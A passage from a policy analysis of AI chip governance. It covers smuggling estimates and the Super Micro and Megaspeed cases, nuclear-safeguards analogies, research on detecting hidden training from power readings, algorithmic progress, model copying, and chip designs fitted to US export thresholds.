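Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumption about what share of smuggling investigators have found. Suppose 150,000 of the listed H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators have found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they have found 25 per cent, it is 600,000, and if they have found 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million.

The second calculation starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal, so reporters can find the sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then added an allowance for deals that bypass middlemen. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the list of cases.

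| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS.

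Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't require guessing how much smuggling is detected. According to a September 2026 comparison summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI describes the $3.2 billion difference as consistent with smuggling, but the figures don't prove it, because customs services often disagree for innocent reasons. For instance, Malaysia might record a server as going to Hong Kong while China records it as coming from Malaysia.

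Searches for individual shipments find much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, and says its total is almost certainly too low. In the Super Micro case alone, prosecutors allege a scheme almost 200 times as large as those 50 shipments.

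### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has changed its position on chip diversion. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. According to Quartz, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, directly contradicted him. By October 2026 the company was instead saying that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

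Whether Nvidia's claim is right depends on what counts as "found". Prosecutors in the Super Micro case value the servers that reached China at $510 million. At Epoch AI's conversion for that case, this is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2 per cent of the 1.2 million or so that China had bought lawfully or made itself. Nvidia's claim holds on that count. Including every public allegation raises the share to about a quarter. On Epoch AI's median estimate, there were more than half as many smuggled chips as lawful and home-made ones, and smuggled chips made up a third of China's total.

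The claim is also weak evidence of the records' quality. Smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so a global registry could be 97 per cent accurate and still be badly wrong about a few buyers in Southeast Asia. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations.

### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested one of its founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, also names Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in Super Micro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Neither the company nor its chief executive is a defendant (Fortune, 2026).

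A Southeast Asian company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the documents named that company as their final destination. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* reports prosecutors' allegations that the documents were false, that the company ordered at the defendants' direction, and that the servers went on to customers in China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. When Super Micro's own compliance staff came to inspect, they were allegedly shown thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real machines.

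If this is true, the order, the shipping papers and the inspection report matched one another but were all wrong. A registry that compares the seller's report with the buyer's would not have caught the error, because people on both sides of the sale were allegedly working together. Inspectors would have needed evidence beyond the paperwork. A replica may look like a real server, but it can't sign a random challenge with an Nvidia chip's secret key.

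Officials could also have compared the orders with the buyer's buildings. Epoch AI quotes prosecutors as writing that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was purchasing. BIS did put a hold on shipments to the company, long before the indictment became public. BIS's November 2026 rule makes sellers ask about a data centre's customers, but an honest answer would not help if the servers never stayed in the data centre.

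Sun pleaded guilty in October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's part in it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The trial appears to have moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but the new date comes from Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, and better-established outlets had still given November. Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its own policies and that it has cooperated with the government.

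### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported more chips than Nvidia has counted at its sites, and the parties dispute the reason. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, costing at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000, more than a third, unaccounted for. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials noticed a similar mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

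Some of the unaccounted-for chips may have been in storage, in transit or at a site missing from Nvidia's catalogue, so they weren't necessarily smuggled. Epoch AI's model allows for any number between zero and 50,000 having gone to China. Megaspeed says that there is no evidence of illegal transfers and that it follows the export rules. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, a summary of a Deutsche Welle report, notes that in December 2025 Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion. It also says that the Chinese company Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer. US rules at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so this isn't evidence of smuggling.

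The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then checked the company on site with Singaporean officers. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The departments promise to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not a finding that any did. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

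Even the "no sell" list may have been a poor guide to what Nvidia was selling. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If both accounts are right, an official who consulted the list would have wrongly concluded that the supply had stopped, even though nobody had lied.

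Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its police and customs service have instead been investigating since February 2025 whether several companies made false declarations when they bought servers. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former director had committed this offence, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role in the company. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that investigations into Megaspeed itself and six other people continue.

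The two governments did not share what they knew. Singapore first heard of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS check and four months after its own investigation began. Since September 2025 it has repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for information about Super Micro, and says it has received little. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reports that Super Micro denies Megaspeed was ever a customer. Epoch AI also treats Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the indictment as different companies.

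Ownership records are in dispute too. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS examined corporate filings and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Both statements could be true, since a person can have ties to China without being listed as a Chinese citizen on a company's share register.

### How nuclear inspectors keep a similar record

Inspectors have worked with similar records for uranium and plutonium for more than half a century. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check these declarations under a system known as safeguards.

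The operator of each plant keeps a ledger and periodically stops to measure everything on site. Inspectors examine the ledger, repeat some of the measurements and work out a balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 kilograms left. If the operator measures 547, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. A large plant may process 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

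Iraq had accepted inspections by the IAEA, whose staff regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the declared reactor fuel and found none missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that had employed thousands of people. In June 1991, near Fallujah, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing trucks that were carrying enrichment equipment away. Some of the enrichment work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not entered.

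The accounts for the declared fuel had been accurate. The IAEA had the legal right to check whether a declaration was complete, but its inspectors had mostly checked whether it was correct. Iraq had also seen how much time it had between inspections. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash effort to extract weapon-grade uranium from the declared fuel before inspectors could find out, but the war cut the effort short.

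In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, related research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit other places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. They can compare a country's declarations with each other and with satellite images and trade records. For example, a country that declared no enrichment but imported centrifuge parts would have to explain the imports.

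More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. It is voluntary, so a country that wants to hide something can decline. Syria has never brought it into force, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that a Syrian building destroyed by an Israeli air strike four years earlier had very likely been an undeclared reactor.

A chip registry backed only by visits to registered data centres would repeat the arrangement that failed in Iraq. Scher and Thiergart's proposals partly avoid this because they would register data centres with or without AI chips. An equivalent of the Additional Protocol would go further and let inspectors enter an unregistered warehouse at short notice. It would also have server builders and electricity suppliers report their deliveries, so that inspectors could look for any missing from the registry.

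#### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are in some ways easier to track than nuclear material. Inspectors count chips one by one, so a gap of 50,000 can't be a measurement error, whereas in a plant that handles powders and liquids they have to estimate a weight. Uranium is also found in rock all over the world, so a country can mine its own for a secret programme, as Iraq partly did. Nobody can make an H100 without TSMC, so it is hard to keep a chip out of the records at the plant where it is made.

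Once a chip has left the plant, it is harder to trace than nuclear material. Enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later, but a server leaves no such trace in the room where it stood. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, but the IAEA's laboratories showed from the composition of its samples that it had done so several times. No laboratory can tell from a chip how many owners it has had or which countries it has been in. A chip in use draws power and gives off heat, but that doesn't distinguish it from any other computer.

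Nuclear inspectors also have a treaty that admits them to the countries that signed it, and their governments own or license nearly every site that holds nuclear material. But chips belong to thousands of private companies, and BIS's agents can visit a company in Singapore only because Singapore allows it.

### Quiet evasion

Scott had studied false declarations for years before he wrote about legibility. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived from 1978 to 1980 in a rice-growing village in the Malaysian state of Kedah. Farmers there owed an Islamic tithe on their harvest, and a provincial religious office had taken over collecting it. Rather than protest or petition, they declared fewer fields than they farmed, reported smaller harvests than they brought in, or handed over rice that was damp or full of straw. The office received only a small part of what the law required. Collectors lived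 among the farmers and rarely pressed them.

Scott called such acts everyday resistance. They need no leader and hardly any planning, and each one is too small to justify punishment, but thousands of them together can defeat a policy. He also noticed that officials often keep quiet about evasion, since admitting it would reveal how little control they have. Manufacturers and government agencies may also keep quiet about chip smuggling. A manufacturer that finds a suspicious customer has to give up the sale, and an agency that publishes a large smuggling figure risks being asked why it didn't act sooner.

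Part of the trade in smuggled chips resembles the village, at least in scale. Reporters have found sellers in China who handle a few dozen chips a month, and catching one of them would change very little. But while Scott's farmers were keeping back food they had grown themselves from an office that gave them little in return, a smuggler who moves thousands of servers is working for profit, on behalf of buyers who include some of the richest companies in the world. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported deals, more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget at the time, which was $55 million.

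A well-funded smuggler can produce better false records than a farmer could, but a large scheme also needs staff, contracts, freight and bank transfers, any of which may later provide evidence. When prosecutors offer a deal, a hired contractor has less reason to stay silent than the farmers' neighbours, who had known them all their lives and had mostly done the same thing. CNAS recommends that Congress reward informants, as the US securities regulator does by paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. It estimates that several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million, which would have meant at least $20 million for whoever reported one.

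## What would accurate records still leave unseen?

If every registry entry were true, every cloud customer were who it claimed to be, and every chip were where it should be, officials would know who holds the computing power and where, but not what anyone does with it. Some of the things they most want to control, such as a finished AI model, would not appear in the records.

### What the chips are doing

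The registry entry for 1,000 H100s is the same whether their holder is training a new model, running an old one for customers or simulating the weather. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that registration and location checks are not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

Researchers have therefore looked for physical signs that distinguish training from other work. To train a model, a chip repeatedly runs it on a batch of data, works backwards to find how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and then updates those numbers. A chip that serves a finished model to customers does only the first step. The update depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on its arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power during the update.

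Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been given examples of. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the program on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for a dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

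Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors already inside the chip, which report power, temperature and memory use once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. The method is cheap, but the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so regulators could rely on it only if the hardware prevented tampering.

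Both programs learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded only the work an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training samples, including disguised ones. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary serving, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip, a site with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

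Kimpson's method has a weakness that Scott would recognise, because the inspector has to record the declared work on the operator's own machines and so depends on a local tracker again. If the operator runs some training during the recording, the program learns to treat training as normal and later misses it. The inspector can test for this by running a known training job, but in one of Kimpson's cases the program passed the test and still missed the hidden training.

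A single power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. The chips in a large training run work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a program caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a site checked every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day. With a full day of readings, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of runs under the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small-scale training, that disguise also made the operator use 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same result. The simulations are encouraging, but nobody has repeated them on a real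 data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

| Method | Main result | Against the strongest disguises | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy | Nine GPU models |
| Sensor on the power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | One H200 |
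| Comparison with declared work (Kimpson) | At least 99.9% of training samples caught | The same, if the reference recording is sound | One H200 |
| Site power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% of runs caught | At least 87% caught over a day | Simulation |

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation a site has done, because the energy a chip spends on each operation varies with the data and the number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They found that power readings alone could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole declared capacity. With the strictest extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the figure falls to 0.059. If that share also applied to H100s, a site with about 5,400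 of them could hide up to 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is the size of run at which the EU's extra duties begin.

Network traffic offers another clue, but researchers have tested it less. Ansari cites an earlier result of 95 per cent accuracy in recognising AI training from combined power, network and chip readings, with cooperative operators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a proposal for treaty inspections, describes devices that would copy only samples of the data passing between chips, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would store a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.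 This design has no test results so far. Operators can also spread work over several sites, which makes it harder to recognise at any one of them.

Inspectors could avoid some of this work by limiting what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still answer customers' text requests but could not usefully take part in a large training run.

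### How much the same chips can do

A count of chips or operations measures a developer's inputs, but developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year.

If the factor is three, a developer who uses 10²⁵ operations next year will get a model that would take 3 × 10²⁵ today, and the year after that, one that would take 9 × 10²⁵. To keep covering the models its threshold covers today, the EU would by then have to lower it from 10²⁵ to about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A cluster of 750 H100s, the size at which BIS's cloud rule begins, would need about fifteen months for a run of 10²⁵ operations today, but only about seven weeks to train an equivalent model two years from now.

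Nobody knows the real factor with any precision. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5, giving the most weight to one that concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

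Algorithmic progress also seems to depend on the size of the training run. For very small runs, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the gain from better hardware. An earlier estimate for language models in general was 22,000-fold.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Strength of a run at a fixed line after two years |
|---|---|---|
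| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small runs | about 1.35× | 1.8× |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 4–36× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10× | 100× |
| Barnett, range of estimates | 3–60× | 9–3,600× |

With a spread this wide, a government could not set a sensible timetable for lowering its line. The gains also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of model design, the switch to the Transformer. If officials lowered the line by the same percentage every year, it would be too strict for long periods and then suddenly too loose.

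Developers can also build a better model with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI probably did this. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then refine it with further training (post-training). New post-training methods that appeared around September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched for $20 million and $2 million with the new methods.

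A list of training runs ranked by size would therefore have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding and search. The size estimates come from outside OpenAI and cover only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In this case, a record of all the chips the company used would have been a better guide to its progress than a record of its largest run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next flagship model.

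A fixed threshold still catches the leading developers, because the largest training runs have also grown about fivefold a year, but it misses more and more of what everyone else can do. Scott's surveyors could tax land by area because a hectare's yield was far more stable than the capability developers get from a unit of computing power, which has about tripled each year.

### Copies of finished models

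Barnett, who works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, notes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models each take up about one terabyte, which anyone with access could copy in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. A model of that size would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so two eight-chip servers could hold it. A site with only those servers would be far too small for the data-centre registry that Scher and Thiergart propose.

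If someone copied a trained model's files, every entry in a chip registry would still be correct. The developer could not prove that all the copies were gone, because deleting one leaves no evidence about the others. Barnett concludes that governments would find it far cheaper to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's files inside a heavily secured and closely monitored data centre. This could work for a model that a company keeps to itself, but it cannot recall one already released.

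Many developers publish their models for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that abilities seen in the best models were likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. If that still holds, officials with a record of who can train the best model will know who will have its abilities first, but not who will have them a year later.

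A developer can also imitate a model without copying it by training a smaller model on its answers. Ansari lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways around compute thresholds. It makes even an honest report hard to interpret. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used for the larger model that supplied its data. If it does not, a company can truthfully report little training compute for a model that could not have existed without a very large one.

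### Chips that never enter the records

The reconciliation sum fails if a factory does not report its output. Chinese factories are not required to report to American officials, and BIS's rules for cloud providers and exporters concern chips subject to US export controls.

Outside estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House hearing that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 for 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. Both figures are more than a year old, and the plan for 2026 doesn't show how many chips Huawei made. Epoch AI estimates that China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a registry without China could still cover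 most of the total, but it would be of little use for a treaty between China and the United States.

Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. Older chips would soon be a small share of the total, but their number would fall only as they broke. The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so if owners registered 95 per cent of them, a million would remain unregistered. Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to let anyone count those in military sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI chips may also sit beside ordinary computers, where they are harder to notice.

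Most proposals also leave out consumer graphics cards, as Rahman and Tajdari note. An RTX 5090, a card sold for gaming, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need 32 of them, but smaller open models fit on one. This gap is therefore a bigger problem for tracking who is running models than for tracking who is training the best ones. Algorithmic progress could change this. Barnett thinks that if a single consumer card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, controlling AI through chips would probably become infeasible.

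### Skill and intent

The nearest thing to mētis in AI is the practical knowledge researchers gain from their own failed and successful experiments. According to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, OpenAI's new post-training methods worked on a smaller model, but its researchers probably had not yet learned how to apply them to one as large as GPT-4.5. Learning this would have taken more experiments, data and time. Most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers. A registry can show that a company has the chips for these experiments, but not what its researchers have learned from them.

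A registry also counts chips the same way whoever uses them. Tadepalli criticises a similar assumption in the standard economic model of research, which adds up researchers as if they were interchangeable. He finds it implausible that, as the model implies, some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If he is right, an experienced team would get far more out of 10,000 H100s than a new one.

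Companies are beginning to record some of this work. Tadepalli describes a catalogue in which Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company has published only the totals.

AI know-how is less tied to one place than the knowledge of Scott's farmers, because researchers publish papers, share code and change employers. Barnett thinks so few researchers can advance the best models that a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. Officials could interview them regularly, unless they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. He warns that watching people would help much less if AI systems came to do most of the research.

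Physical measurements cannot reveal intent either. A hospital training a model to analyse scans and a criminal group training one to attack computers could produce the same cycle in their power readings. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help check many kinds of claim, including claims about how a company develops its models. Officials trying to establish a model's purpose would therefore again depend on knowledgeable insiders, whom standard records were meant to make unnecessary.

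### Which gaps matter most for each aim

How much each gap matters depends on what officials want the records for. The gaps can't be measured on a common scale, so their ranking here, with 1 as the most serious, is a judgement.

| Gap | Stopping smuggling | Watching frontier training | Verifying a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chips are doing | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 | 2 | 3 |
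| Copies of finished models | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Chips outside the records | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Skill and intent | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An export official trying to keep chips out of China has little need to know what the chips are used for, since the rules mostly forbid the transfer regardless of use. Unregistered chips matter most to this official, because a smuggler can move them without creating a gap in the registry. Copies of models matter next most, because smuggled chips are meant for building or running models, and a buyer who can download a good model needs fewer chips.

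Chips missing from the records matter less to officials who want to watch the most advanced training, because a few large companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. But it is hard to tell when these companies are training models, because they also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Officials could ask the companies directly, as BIS proposed in 2024, and check the answers against power readings. They would also have to revise their compute thresholds often.

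Treaty inspectors have the hardest task, because the government itself may be hiding the work. Even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a forbidden training run if a state kept them off the registry. Tamper-resistant meters to count operations on registered chips do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and four more years to deploy them widely. If a run using the same amount of computing becomes three times as strong each year, a limit set today would by then allow a run at least 400 times as strong.

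If a developer had already trained a model that the parties considered dangerous, a treaty would have to deal with copies of that model first. Inspectors would then have to look for a pair of servers instead of a data centre.

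## Does measuring chips change how they are made, sold and housed?

Scott's strongest claim is that officials' categories often remake what they are meant to record. He calls this a "fiscal Heisenberg principle", after the idea in physics that measuring a particle disturbs it. Two of his cases, a French tax and a Tanzanian resettlement campaign, show different ways this can happen.

### Windows and villages

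France taxed doors and windows from the late 1790s until 1917. Scott supposes that the tax's inventor used the number of openings to estimate the size of a house, since an assessor could count them without going inside or measuring anything. Peasants built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The state could make up the lost revenue by raising the tax on each opening, but according to Scott the harm to the health of country people lasted more than a century.

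Scott's one-paragraph account gives no count of houses. The English window tax, which began in 1696, offers better evidence. The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab studied it in *The Window Tax*. In the mid-eighteenth century a house with nine windows was not taxed on them, while a house with ten was taxed sixpence on each, or five shillings a year. The rate rose again at fifteen windows and at twenty. Local tax records from those years show unusually many houses with exactly nine, fourteen or nineteen windows. If export limits affect chips in the same way, some chips should have figures just under the limit.

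Officials in Tanzania reorganised the countryside so that they could administer it. At independence, about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered outside villages. President Julius Nyerere wanted them in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and where they could farm together with tractors. He first insisted that nobody should be forced to move, but in December 1973 he made village living compulsory. At least 5 million people moved between 1973 and 1976, and officials burned many of their old homes to stop them from returning. Scott notes that administrators preferred to put the new villages along main roads, where they could most easily reach and monitor them, although this rarely made economic sense. Roughly 60 per cent of the villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming.

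Scott calls the Tanzanian state relatively benign and weak, and treats the campaign largely as a welfare project, not purely as a bureaucratic convenience. He also blames it for huge food imports from 1973 to 1975. That is only partly convincing, because Nyerere's order came at the end of 1973 and drought also cut harvests in those years. In a few regions, officials only declared existing settlements to be planned villages, and the communal fields were typically far smaller than the official figures.

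### Chips built to fit the limit

Like the window tax, export limits impose a burden based on a number. On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips for China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing figure of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and links to other chips with a total speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then the company's most widely used AI chip, met both limits, with a processing figure of 4,992 and a total link speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

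Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the H100's links from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800. The H800 had more than three times the permitted processing figure, but its links were slow enough to avoid the licence requirement. Link speed matters much more when thousands of chips train one model than when a chip works alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and adapted its software to the slower links by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

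BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) revised the 2022 rule. It dropped the link limit and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. It also began to measure performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without that measure, a maker could have sold one powerful chip as several small ones, each under the limit. The revised rule also covered weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

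Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just under BIS's limits. It was about as large as the H100 but did arithmetic at only 15 per cent of the speed. BIS did not measure memory, and there Nvidia made no cuts. The H20 had 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the H100, and could read it about a fifth faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can answer users' requests, so the H20 was much better at running models than its TPP suggested.

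In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders. The government let sales resume that summer.

The next change went the other way, with BIS apparently fitting the limit to an existing chip. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips for China with a review of each application on its merits. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

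| Chip | Limits at the time | The chip's figures | Result for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022: 4,800 processing and 600 GB/s links | 4,992 and 600 GB/s | Licence needed |
| A800 | Same | 4,992 and 400 GB/s | No licence until October 2023 |
| H800 | Same | About 15,800 and 400 GB/s | No licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2023: TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | 2,368, with a density of about 2.9 | No licence until April 2025 |
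| H200 | 2026: TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s memory | About 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s | Licence considered case by case |
| MI325X | Same | About 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s | Licence considered case by case |

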